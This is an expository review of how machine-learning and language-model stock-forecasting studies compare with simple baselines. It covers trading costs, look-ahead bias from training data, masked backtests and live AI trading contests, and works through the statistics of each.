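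Costs also change with market conditions. During the COVID-19 crisis, the cost of trading a typical amount of an S&P 100 stock rose from 0.029% to 0.205%, according to an analysis published by Markets Media. Even if the average price move had quadrupled, the edge needed to break even would have risen by about three quarters. A backtest with one fixed cost exaggerates profits from such periods. This matters for Chu's study of SPY, where much of the extra return came from the first half of 2020. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026) found that spreads in large American stocks were still elevated in the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of shares available at the quoted prices was the lowest of the year.

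### Comparing an index-timing rule with buy-and-hold

An index-timing rule holds an index fund when the model forecasts a rise and cash when it forecasts a fall. The alternative for most investors is buy-and-hold, which needs no forecasts and almost no trading.

The rule and buy-and-hold earn different returns only while the rule is in cash. Each period in cash adds the cost of one round trip, c, so the rule beats buy-and-hold only if the index does worse than cash by more than c in the average period. If each period lasts one day, the average move is 0.7%, c is 0.05% and cash earns no interest, 53.6% of the forecasts of a fall have to be right. That is demanding if prices fall on only 47% of all days, because random forecasts of a fall would be right only about 47% of the time.

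Raw returns alone don't make a fair comparison, because a rule that is often in cash takes less risk. The table uses the rough index from the first section, which earns 5% a year above the safe interest rate with a volatility of 15%, and an invented rule that holds the index on 60% of days. Trading costs are not yet included.

| Strategy | Return above safe rate | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
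| Buy-and-hold | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.33 |
| Timing rule, in the index on 60% of days | 4.0% | 11.6% | 0.34 |
| Random timing, in the index on 60% of days | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0.26 |
| Constant mix of 77% index and 23% cash | 3.9% | 11.6% | 0.33 |

The rule earned less than buy-and-hold but more than random timing, so it chose its days well. But an investor would hardly have benefited, because the constant mix earned almost the same return at the same risk. If the rule makes 25 round trips a year at a cost of 0.05% each, its return falls to about 2.8%, and the constant mix is clearly better. A study should therefore compare the rule with random timing that spends equal time in the market, to test whether the forecasts contained information, and with buy-and-hold scaled to equal risk, to test whether they were worth using.

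*Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) points out that most estimates of the value of predicting returns ignore trading costs, although timing the market requires active trading. It concludes that the benefit may be minimal even when the predictability is statistically significant. Adjusting for risk can also change which strategy looks best. Money.ca describes a test on more than 100 shares over 20 years in which an AI tool had the highest raw return, nearly 14% a year, but with very large swings. On the steadier shares, buy-and-hold returned about 7.9% a year and beat every AI tool once returns were adjusted for risk.

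### Fischer and Krauss on S&P 500 shares

A much-cited study shows how much a hit rate only slightly above 50% can earn when the moves are large. In *Deep learning with long short-term memory networks for financial market predictions*, Fischer and Krauss (2017) forecast whether each S&P 500 share would do better or worse than the median share on the next day. A share that fell could therefore count as "better" if the median share fell further. They trained an LSTM on 750 days of data, using only each share's last 240 daily returns as input, and traded on its forecasts for the next 250 days. They then moved both windows forward and repeated the process, for 23 rounds of trading between December 1992 and October 2015.

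Each day they bought the ten shares with the highest predicted probability of beating the median and sold short the ten with the lowest. They deducted 0.05% for each purchase or sale, or 0.10% for a round trip. The daily returns in the table are the sum of the returns on the bought and shorted halves, so replacing every position costs 0.20% a day.

| Model | Hit rate | Daily return before costs | Daily return after costs | Yearly Sharpe ratio after costs |
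|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 54.3% | 0.46% | 0.26% | 2.34 |
| Random forest | 53.8% | 0.43% | 0.23% | 1.87 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 53.7% | 0.32% | 0.12% | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 52.2% | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.10 |

For comparison, the market returned 0.04% a day with a Sharpe ratio of 0.35. Luck does not plausibly explain the models' returns, because the best of 100,000 randomly chosen series of portfolios averaged only 0.05% a day before costs. The random forest had almost the same hit rate as the feed-forward network but earned about twice as much after costs, so it must have been right on larger moves or wrong on smaller ones.

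The break-even formula helps explain how a hit rate of 54.3% could be so profitable. The LSTM chose very volatile shares, with a daily standard deviation of about 3.4% over the previous 20 days, compared with 2.0% for the average share. Under a normal distribution, that means an average daily move of about 2.7%, which lowers the break-even hit rate to 51.9%. The formula then gives a gain of 0.23% per position before costs, exactly half of the reported 0.46% for the two sides together. The match is partly luck, since real returns have fat tails and the moves that matter are those relative to the median share.

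The profits came only from stocks at the top and bottom of the ranking. When Fischer and Krauss bought 100 stocks and shorted 100, the LSTM earned 0.17% a day before costs, less than the 0.20% needed to cover trading costs. An investor with too much money to put into only twenty positions would therefore have had a much weaker strategy.

A simple rule also reproduced part of the LSTM's result. The LSTM mostly bought shares that had just fallen sharply and shorted shares that had just risen. Fischer and Krauss built a rule that bought the ten shares with the worst five-day returns and shorted the ten with the best. It earned 0.23% a day before costs and 0.03% after them, and its returns explained just over half of the variance in the LSTM's returns. The LSTM captured patterns beyond this rule, but much of its profit came from the well-known tendency of recent price moves to reverse.

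### The decline after 2010

Profits after costs fell greatly over the 22 years, which the overall averages don't show. The daily averages below are calculated from Fischer and Krauss's totals for those profits, based on investing an average of one dollar a day.

| Period | LSTM profit per dollar | Random forest profit per dollar | LSTM daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2000 | over $11 | over $8 | about 0.55% |
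| 2001–2009 | $4 | $5.60 | about 0.18% |
| 2010–October 2015 | about zero | loss of more than $1 | about zero |

The largest profits, those from the 1990s, are also the least realistic. Fischer and Krauss acknowledge that LSTMs did not exist until 1997 and were impractical for trading until the late 2000s, so nobody could have earned the LSTM's returns then. The assumed costs are also too low for that decade. Until 1997, most American share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread on a $50 share was 0.25%. Under the simple formula, that spread alone would raise the break-even hit rate for these volatile shares to 54.6%.

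Wide spreads can create a false reversal. If a share's last trade of the day is a sale at the bid, its closing price is slightly low, and the next day's close will tend to be higher even if the share's value has not changed. A backtest that buys at the first close counts this rise as profit, although a real buyer would have paid the ask. Part of the later decline may therefore be due to narrower spreads rather than a loss of real predictability.

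In the journal version, Fischer and Krauss (2018) conclude that the excess returns seem to have been "arbitraged away" from 2010, meaning that other traders exploited the pattern until it was no longer profitable. This would fit the spread of such methods among professionals. But a profit of about zero after costs of 0.20% a day implies a return of roughly 0.20% a day before costs, so the LSTM's forecasts still contained information after 2010, though only enough to cover the cost of trading.

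Later evidence mostly supports the finding that the gains have shrunk. CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* summarises research with data up to 2023, which found that the gains from neural networks and a penalised linear model weakened in recent years, especially after 2020. These gains, measured before costs, were concentrated in small shares that are hard to trade. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for S&P 500 Return Prediction*, from the newsletter harbourfrontquant, describes a test of 12 models that switched between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills from 1970 to 2024. With regular retraining, models could profit over the whole period, but trading costs and the market's quick adaptation limited those profits.

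The main contrary result comes from *High performance stock index trading via neural networks and trees*, a later version of Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis's LSTM study that added tree models. It reported returns of 333% to 497% on four American indexes from 2010 to 2019, more than buy-and-hold. Both findings could be true, because timing an index is a different task from choosing among 500 shares. However, the earlier version left out trading costs, and the later version's returns are strong evidence against a decline only if they hold up after realistic costs.

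Trading differently may recover some of the lost profit. In *Machine learning and the implementable efficient frontier*, Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (2026) argue that models built without regard to trading costs rely too much on short-lived signals in small companies' shares, and so earn poor returns after costs. Their method accounts for these costs when choosing the portfolio, and they report better returns after costs at each level of risk. Fischer and Krauss rebuilt their portfolios every day regardless of trading costs, so their strategy is an obvious candidate for this method.

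### Patterns too weak to learn or to trade

*Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets* distinguishes predictable returns from exploitable ones. A return is predictable if its average after a given pattern differs from zero, and exploitable if the size of that average exceeds the trading cost.

Suppose a pattern gives a true hit rate of 52.5% on a share that moves by 0.7% every day, up or down. About ten years of daily data are enough to detect the pattern reliably. The expected gain before costs is 0.035% a day, so a trader who pays 0.05% for each one-day position loses money, even if they know the pattern perfectly.

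Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, also distinguishes detectable patterns from investable ones, and proposes a "learnability threshold" below which a learning program can no longer extract anything useful from market data, even though the data contain apparent statistical regularities. The underlying paper, *Beyond Random Walks*, examines the idea in simulated markets, some with clear structure and some dominated by noise. It compares a fixed, transparent trading rule with a learning agent trained to copy it, varying market complexity and trading costs. When the signal was too weak relative to the noise, the learning agent stopped improving results, but the fixed rule continued to perform consistently.

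This supports using a simple rule as a baseline, but it is limited evidence about real share prices. An agent that learns by copying a rule has little chance to discover anything better, so the design favours the rule. The threshold must also depend on the learning method and the amount of training data, so an investor cannot use a value from one simulation to judge whether a particular share is predictable. A simulated market also may not adapt to new traders as a real one does.

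The threshold also combines two obstacles, too little data and trading costs, which have different remedies. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* addresses the first. It derives a lower bound on the gap between how well a model fits new data and how well the best possible model would fit them. For many standard predictors of returns the gap is large, which implies that the true predictability is often many times the measured figure. More data or a better model could recover some of that predictability, but neither would help with the 52.5% pattern above, which the trader already knows perfectly. To profit from that pattern, the trader would need a round-trip cost below 0.035% or a signal that lasts long enough to trade less often.

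## Testing language models and other pretrained models

A pretrained model has already been trained, usually by a company, on a very large body of text or prices. Testing it on 2024 may be unfair even if the researcher supplies only data from before each forecast, because the training data may include what happened in 2024. The forecast depends on both the last date in the inputs, which the researcher controls, and the training cutoff, which is the last date in the training data. Splitting the test data in time order controls only the input date.

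Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much of the past a model can reproduce by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how named American shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model received no market data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction, and the rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for a small Llama model.

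*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found a similar break using a score that estimates how likely an outcome was to be in a model's training data. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score was clearly positive up to the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero the following year.

Few trading studies address whether the language model had already trained on the test period. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counted 80 systems in which a language model makes trades, and 50 of them reported a time-ordered split. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether papers reported if the model had trained on the test period. Of 16 papers to which the question applied, 11 reported nothing, five gave partial information and none covered it fully.

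### Does knowing the future help?

Such a model may look better than it is. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, using five time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of numerical series instead of text. Each model's developers had trained a separate version for each year, on data up to the end of that year. The models forecast a stock market's average monthly return above the safe interest rate over the next 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, for the United States and 13 other countries, starting in 2001.

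A fair test of a forecast made at the start of 2010 uses the vintage trained only up to the end of 2009. Chen and colleagues gave the same return history to the vintages trained up to 2010, 2011 and 2012 and compared the errors. The forecasts made without later training data were already informative. For the United States, the best-documented model's squared error on these forecasts was 3.45% lower than the historical average's at one month and 15.12% lower at six months.

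Training on future data mostly made the forecasts worse. For the American market, the later vintages of models trained on American shares had larger squared errors in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and horizon. The median increase in error was 5.94% of the historical average's squared error. Changing vintages does not explain this by itself, since in the example, moving from the 2008 vintage to the 2009 one lowered the error by 0.72 points on average, while moving from 2009 to 2010 raised it by 5.65 points. An investor who used the later vintages to choose between shares and cash would also have done worse, by a median of 1.77 percentage points a year after allowing for risk and before trading costs.

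The arithmetic of squared errors explains how extra knowledge can hurt. Let e be the error of the honest forecast and D the amount by which the later vintage changes it. The improvement is

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.6% and the market returns 1.0%, so e is 0.4. Raising the forecast by 0.3 reduces the squared error by 0.15. Raising it by 1.0 increases the squared error by 0.20, even though the change is in the right direction. The later vintages changed the forecasts a lot (for one model, the predicted direction flipped in 27.9% of months), but the changes did not match the errors closely enough to reduce the squared error.

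This result is only partly reassuring. The models had trained on daily returns of individual companies, but the test used monthly returns of whole markets, without names or dates. A model has little chance of recalling an answer from its training data in that form. The result also depended on the training data. When the models were trained on shares from around the world, the later vintages did better than the one trained only on data from before the test period in 12 of the 20 American combinations.

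Language models can receive a company's name and a date, which makes recall easier. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text up to a given date with counterparts that had look-ahead, using each to score news for a share portfolio. Look-ahead raised the portfolio's average return for all three models, by about 10%, 17% and 64%. The model with the lowest return had the largest increase, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46. The other two achieved most of their return without look-ahead.

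A language model that can reproduce past market outcomes may not use them when trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna for 20-day forecasts with and without the companies' names, and including the names did not improve the forecasts. In 43 paired trading simulations with several models, showing real names and dates raised the average return by 1.3 percentage points. But in 38 of those pairs, the models also had more exposure to the market when shown the names and dates, and they chose shares no better. A different prompt might bring out more of what a model has stored. Researchers cannot predict the size or sign of the bias from stored outcomes, so they cannot subtract it afterwards and have to keep those outcomes out of the test.

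### Four ways to keep the outcome out

| Remedy | What it blocks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test only after the training cutoff | Outcomes in the training data | Short samples |
| Hide names and dates | Recall prompted by a name or date | Other details may identify the case |
| Use a model trained only on text up to a date | Outcomes in the training data, for any period | Costly, so usually a weaker model |
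| Trade live | Every outcome, since none exists yet | Slow, and limited to one market period |

Testing on data from after the training cutoff is the simplest remedy, but commercial models do not stay current for long. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Luna, so only about 180 trading days were available by mid-November. If a model with a true hit rate of 55% makes one forecast a day, 180 days of forecasts would give a significant result only about 35% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 620 trading days, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model. Xu and colleagues add that outsiders cannot verify the cutoff a vendor states. They also warn against treating a drop in performance after the cutoff as proof of memorisation, because the market may have changed at the same time.

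Hiding identities allows longer tests. Wang's masked version replaces share names with aliases and dates with numbers, starts all prices at 100, and hides well-known people and products in the headlines. A headline about a record fine for a search engine would still be easy to identify with the name removed. Masking can also remove knowledge that a forecaster could fairly use, such as which companies are banks. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned is not a substitute, since earlier research found that such instructions fail.

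Models trained only on text from before a fixed date avoid both problems, provided the texts are dated correctly. A web page dated 2015 but edited in 2019 could introduce later information. Training a separate model for every year of a backtest is expensive, and a model that stops at 2012 has less text to learn from than a current one. A stronger model might therefore succeed where the 2012 model fails, and good results from the 2012 model do not validate a commercial model with a later cutoff.

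In live trading, a model has no way to learn the outcome before predicting it. But as Wang points out, each trading day happens only once, so researchers can't repeat a contest to see whether the same model would win again, and models released later can't be tested live on the same days.

### Ten models and 300 anonymous Chinese shares

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten language models on masked data. The models traded the shares in China's CSI 300 index from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026, starting with one million yuan each. They received only prices, volumes and figures calculated from these, with aliases instead of names and day numbers instead of dates. Orders went through at the next day's open, at a cost of 0.05% for purchases and 0.15% for sales.

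To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked cases and asked them to identify the share and the date. The most successful model included the right share in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model identified both the share and the date (within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases. Five blind guesses among 300 shares would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, so some information gets through the mask, although Zhu and colleagues consider it effective. The joint figure also understates the risk that a model could time the market, because that requires only the date. For example, the index rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, and a model might recognise that rise without identifying any company.

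The best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. Five of the ten models beat the index and five did not. To find out where the returns came from, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression across all the shares each day:

rᵢ = f + Σ xᵢₖλₖ + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the return of share i, and f is the part of that return common to all shares. Each xᵢₖ measures how strongly the share has one of nine style characteristics, such as recent momentum or high volatility, and λₖ is the return to that style that day. The remainder εᵢ is specific to the share. Weighting the remainders by the model's holdings gives its selection return, the part of its return that could reflect skill at picking individual shares.

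| Model | Total return | From the market | From styles | From selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 85.3% | 41.8% | 29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 11.8% | −14.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5% | 15.5% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0% | 16.6% | +0.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6% | 26.4% | −7.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 21.9% | 29.5% | 17.5% | −13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 38.3% | 23.6% | −38.5% |
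| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4% | 38.5% | 23.1% | −43.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | −3.6% | 39.5% | 27.5% | −61.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1% | 22.0% | −77.8% |

The parts do not add up to the total return, mainly because the total is the median of several runs and the breakdown is their average. Even so, in the breakdown, none of Qwen's lead comes from share selection. Its return came from owning shares while the market rose and from favouring investment styles that did well. All ten models gained from styles, including the two with negative total returns, so those gains do not distinguish good models from bad ones.

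The small differences at the top of the selection column could easily be due to chance. If we assume that the share-specific part of a portfolio's return has a volatility of 10% a year, its standard error over the whole test is about 15 percentage points. The six best selection returns are all within one standard error of zero. The four worst are much further from zero, and those models also traded far more than the others.

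Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models, trained on data up to 2022, with the same trading rules. The best returned 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, but its Sharpe ratio was 2.02 against Qwen's 1.13, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4% against Qwen's 24.5%. LightGBM, the tree model from earlier sections, returned 66.2%. These models are more relevant baselines than the index for anyone considering using a language model on price data.

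*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) cites the study as evidence for its title. Klement warns that a model tested inside its training window has indirect information about the future, and notes that only half the masked models beat the index and that their best selection return was 0.2%. (Klement gives the length of the test as 16 months, but the dates span 27.) The doubts about these ten portfolios are well founded, but the evidence is too narrow to support the title, because the models received no news, company accounts or analysts' reports, and language models are best at reading such text.

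### A crowd of one hundred investors

QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises a study by Steven Edwards that used the other common remedy, testing after the model's cutoff. Edwards wrote descriptions of 100 investors with different philosophies, such as value, momentum and contrarian investing, and had GPT-4o play each one and choose 50 American shares. The 50 shares chosen most often formed the portfolio. The test covered 561 trading days from January 2024, after GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff.

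With holdings weighted by company size, the portfolio returned 29.5% a year, compared with 15.3% for the S&P 500 fund SPY. After Edwards removed the part of the return explained by six standard factors, including the market, company size and momentum, an annual alpha of 9.65% remained. Its t-statistic was 3.27, which would normally count as strong evidence.

Edwards nevertheless attributes most of it to large technology shares, which rose sharply during this period because of enthusiasm for AI. All 50 shares were in the S&P 500. When Edwards asked GPT-4o once to pick shares, without describing an investor, 92% of its picks matched the crowd's portfolio. Twenty-five of the invented investors reproduced about 88% of that portfolio. The hundred investors therefore gave nearly the same opinion, which followed how prominent companies were in the media.

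The t-statistic measures how steadily this portfolio beat what the factors predicted. The test contains only one portfolio, so the t-statistic cannot show how reliably GPT-4o picks good ones, however many days Edwards held it. A useful baseline would be the 50 largest American companies in January 2024, weighted in the same way, because if they did as well, the language model added nothing. Edwards concludes that one market cycle cannot show whether the alpha reflects real information, and calls for tests in other conditions.

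### Six months of Rallies Arena

Rallies Arena is a contest in which language models each trade shares with $100,000 of virtual money. In August 2026, *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳, 2026) reported these results for the previous six months.

| Contestant | Return |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +77.8% |
| Grok | +60.7% |
| Claude | +24.6% |
| Gemini | +23.8% |
| S&P 500 | about +13% |
| DeepSeek | +5.4% |
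| Qwen | −28% |

Four of the six beat the index, and the average return of all six was 27.4%, more than twice the index's. But the returns have a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so the average has a standard error of about 15.5 points, which is larger than its 14-point lead over the index. The true standard error may be larger still, because this calculation treats the six as independent, and several may have owned the same shares.

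The winner's return is no better as evidence. If six traders had no skill and their returns varied around the index's 13% with the same standard deviation of 38 points, the best of the six would average about 61% and the worst about −35%. One would expect a spread this wide if each contestant held a few very volatile shares.

Extending the contest would make the test more powerful, but only slowly. Suppose a trader truly beats the index by 10 percentage points a year on average, and the yearly volatility of that lead is 54 points (38 points over six months). A test would need about 180 years of data to detect the advantage with 80% power. If the volatility were 20 points, which is more typical of a diversified portfolio, it would need about 25 years.

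The rankings in the same contest changed within months. At the end of January 2026, according to the website Aigazine, Grok 4 led with a gain of 8.2%, and GPT 5.2 was near the bottom. In March, Dudov reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was first with a gain of 9.4%, while three GPT models had lost between 4.1% and 9.0%. Dudov concluded that GPT models could not beat the market. By August, ChatGPT was first by a wide margin. The companies released new versions during the year, so the names do not always refer to the same model.

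### Other live contests

Alpha Arena, run by the American research company Nof1, has AI models trade with real money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reviews its first two rounds. In the first, six models traded cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days in October and November 2025. Qwen gained 22.3% and DeepSeek 4.9%, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%. About a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross simulated random trading in the same assets and had planned to point out that gains of that size were not unlikely without skill, but most of the gains disappeared first.

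In the second round, eight models traded tokens linked to American technology shares under four sets of rules. Only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok did best overall, though an earlier version had lost 45% in the first round. Frequent trading was costly again. Under one set of rules, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok made only 158.

The winners' returns give a misleading picture of live contests. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests, and at least one model made money in each, but the median model made a profit in only two (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The median is more useful because someone choosing a model in advance does not know which one will win.

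### Repeating the test

Unlike a live contest, a simulation on past data can be repeated with the same model. Wang ran six language models 91 times in total on 56 large American shares, over three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The models received news only after its publication time and traded at the next open, with trading costs included. Two runs that differed only in the random seed, which affects details such as the aliases, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst model in 2026 was 8.7 points, so a ranking based on one run of each model would be mostly noise.

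None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha after Wang removed the effects of the market and three styles. A single run was very unlikely to have one, because the standard error of its alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. The average alpha over all runs, which is better evidence, was −2.3% a year, with an uncertainty interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

Individual decisions provide a larger sample than yearly returns. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales, counting a purchase as right if the share did better than SPY over the next five trading days and a sale as right if it did worse. Of these decisions, 50% were right. Wang also compared each run with random versions that replaced each share with another from the same sector on the same day, much as Gui's random traders replace a model's timing. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of its random versions, compared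 with an expected 50th for a model with no skill.

The models in this test ranged from a very small one to mid-sized commercial ones, so stronger models may do better. Anyone can run the same simulation on a newer model, but its training data may include all three periods. Only days after its training cutoff would be free of that problem.

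## What comparisons with baselines have found

Studies that test models against simple rules on later data have produced mixed results. Most of the favourable results come from ranking many shares, or from comparing machine learning with other statistical models. Most studies that forecast whether a single share or index will rise find little or no advantage over a simple rule.

### Better than econometric models

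Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Bridging the divide in financial market forecasting*, asked why machine-learning researchers report accurate and profitable forecasts when financial economists expect neither. They simulated forecasts for 34 financial indices over six years. The best machine-learning methods were more accurate than the best econometric methods, the statistical models economists traditionally use. Predictability and profit depended on how mature the market was, how far ahead the model forecast, and how the researchers assessed it. Technical indicators appeared to carry little information.

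This is evidence that machine learning predicts better than older models. But an econometric model can do worse than always predicting a rise, so beating one does not show that machine learning beats that simplest rule.

### Forecasting direction instead of value

Zhao, Cheng and Shang, whose paper is mentioned in the section on costs, trained two sets of models on the same 26 economic and technical indicators. One set forecast the size of the stock market's excess return (its return above the safe interest rate), and the other forecast only whether it would be positive. According to Quantpedia, a random forest got the direction right 61.3% of the time when trained on direction and 58.8% when trained on size. Linear models got it right 54.9% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

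Most of the improvement came from predicting falls. A cautious forecast of the return's value stays close to the average return, which is positive, so its sign is nearly always "up". Training on direction fits a model more closely to the boundary between rises and falls. This is a good reason to prefer direction as a target, but it does not show that the models beat a rule that always predicts "up". Quantpedia's summary does not give the share of periods with positive excess returns, but if it were 60%, the better random forest would be only 1.3 percentage points more accurate than that rule.

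The economic results need a similar check. Zhao and colleagues measured the benefit to an investor with a stated dislike of risk (a risk-aversion coefficient of 3). When they set the amount held in shares according to the predicted probability of a rise, most models did significantly better than buy-and-hold. However, such an investor may prefer to hold less than 100% in shares anyway. For the rough index used throughout, with an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 15%, the best constant holding is

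0.05 / (3 × 0.15²) = 74%

If the percentage of the portfolio held in shares equals the predicted probability of a rise, a useless model that always predicts 60% produces a constant 60% holding. After a deduction for risk, its extra return is worth 1.8% a year to this investor, compared with 1.6% for buy-and-hold. A constant mix of shares and cash would therefore be a fairer baseline. Only the random forest, one penalised linear model and some combinations of models passed the stricter test of beating both buy-and-hold and forecasts from the historical average, after costs and with both kinds of forecast.

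### Ranking many shares

The best-known favourable evidence comes from forecasting the size of returns rather than their direction. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) forecast monthly returns for nearly 30,000 shares, using data from 1957 to 2016 and more than 900 signals. They then bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. With larger companies weighted more heavily, a neural network's portfolio had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the baseline, a regression on three characteristics (company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and momentum).

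Ranking shares, as Fischer and Krauss's study does, differs from timing the market because only a share's performance relative to the others counts. The market's general movement largely cancels out, so a rising market does not inflate the model's results.

Ranking also gives a weak signal many more chances to pay. Suppose a trader sizes each position in proportion to the forecast, and forecasts have a correlation of ρ with returns. With n independent bets a year, the Sharpe ratio is roughly

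Sharpe ratio = ρ × √n

because the expected gains grow in proportion to n while their volatility grows with √n. If ρ is 0.05, timing one index every month gives a ratio of 0.17. Making the equivalent of 100 independent bets every month gives 1.7. The same skill could be worthless for timing an index and valuable for ranking.

Gu and colleagues' forecasts were about this weak. Their best models explained 0.33% to 0.40% of the variance in individual shares' monthly returns. The higher figure corresponds to a hit rate of 52% by the formula from the first section.

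An investor who timed the S&P 500 by combining the neural network's forecasts for individual shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, against 0.51 for buy-and-hold. This is one of the better results for index timing, but it is much less certain than the size of the gap might make it seem. If the test covers 30 years and the two strategies' returns have a 0.7 correlation, the difference of 0.26 is a little under two standard errors.

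### What trading costs do to the ranking gains

When Gu and colleagues gave every company the same weight, the neural network's Sharpe ratio rose from 1.35 to 2.45. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from small companies, whose shares are usually the most expensive to trade. This fits the research up to 2023 in the section on costs.

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, studied daily rankings of shares with and without trading costs. Their strongest conventional baseline was CatBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence. Using the last 512 daily returns of American shares, its portfolio earned 47% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.39, although its hit rate on direction was only about 51%. These figures are roughly compatible under the formula above. A 51% hit rate implies a correlation of about 0.03, so a Sharpe ratio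 that high would require the equivalent of some 160 independent bets a day, which a ranking of thousands of shares could provide.

The models could rank shares, but whether the rankings were profitable depended almost entirely on trading costs. A return of 47% a year is about 0.19% a day. A portfolio that replaced every position daily would lose about as much to trading costs, which Fischer and Krauss assumed to be 0.20% a day. In Rahimikia and colleagues' cost tables, some models had a positive Sharpe ratio at a charge of 0.20%, but all had a negative one at 0.40%.

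### Next-day direction of single shares

The results are much weaker for models that forecast each share's direction separately. In the master's thesis *Predicting stock price direction using machine learning models*, Pinto (2022) trained a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest for each of 440 companies in the S&P 500. The inputs were 18 technical indicators and 18 candlestick patterns, which are shapes that traders look for in charts of daily prices. Pinto trained the models on data from 2010 to June 2021, tuned them on the rest of 2021, and tested them on the first half of 2022.

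The random forest was right 50.22% of the time, the neural network 50.04% and the support vector machine 49.21%. Pinto's "naive" rule, which guessed at random, scored 50.17%. The test has about 54,600 forecasts, but far fewer are independent, because most shares fell together. In the worst case worked out in the section on significance, where hits on the same day have a correlation of 0.19, the standard error would be about two percentage points. All three models scored within one percentage point of the random rule, so the differences are smaller than that error.

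Random guessing was also harder to beat than always predicting a rise over these six months. The average share lost 15.43%, which, at a daily volatility of 2%, implies that it rose on only about 47% of days.

Comparing returns with the wrong baseline can make a model look successful. All three models lost less than buy-and-hold, with average losses of 6.85% to 10.04%. But the random guesser lost only 7.14%, about half as much as buy-and-hold, as expected from holding each share about half the time. In the energy sector, buy-and-hold gained 29.80%, the guesser gained 21.24%, and the models gained only 10.27% to 21.43%.

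Pinto concludes that the indicators and patterns have no relation to the next day's direction, but the test is too limited to support a claim that strong. It covers six months and three kinds of model, and could have missed an edge of one or two percentage points.

Zhou, Stern and Laasri (2018) reached a similar result with Apple shares in *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions*. They used the previous three days' data to forecast whether the price would rise between the next day's open and close. On the test data, logistic regression was right 49.2% of the time, LightGBM 47.9% and XGBoost 47.7%. LightGBM had been right on 92.8% of the training days, so it had mostly memorised them. The test set was the last fifth of the data since 2005, roughly 700 days, so even 47.7% is only 1.2 standard errors below 50%, too small a gap to show that the models were reliably wrong.

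Zhou and colleagues also forecast Apple's closing price with a linear regression. The regression's forecast was within 2% of the actual price on 75.5% of days, compared with 76.6% for the no-change forecast.

### Foundation models and the base rate

Time-series foundation models have done well on general forecasting tasks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three of these models, and in one broad benchmark each had a lower error than every statistical or neural baseline. The models were "zero-shot", meaning they had no further training on the series they were forecasting. Several studies have tested whether that success carries over to share prices.

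*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) retested a version of Google's TimesFM that Cheung had fine-tuned on share prices, after it appeared to predict their direction over about six months with 77.8% accuracy. That score came from only about 45 test windows, which gives a 95% interval of 64% to 87% even if the windows were independent. In the new test, on many more shares and with data from 2024 to 2026, the fine-tuned model was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time.

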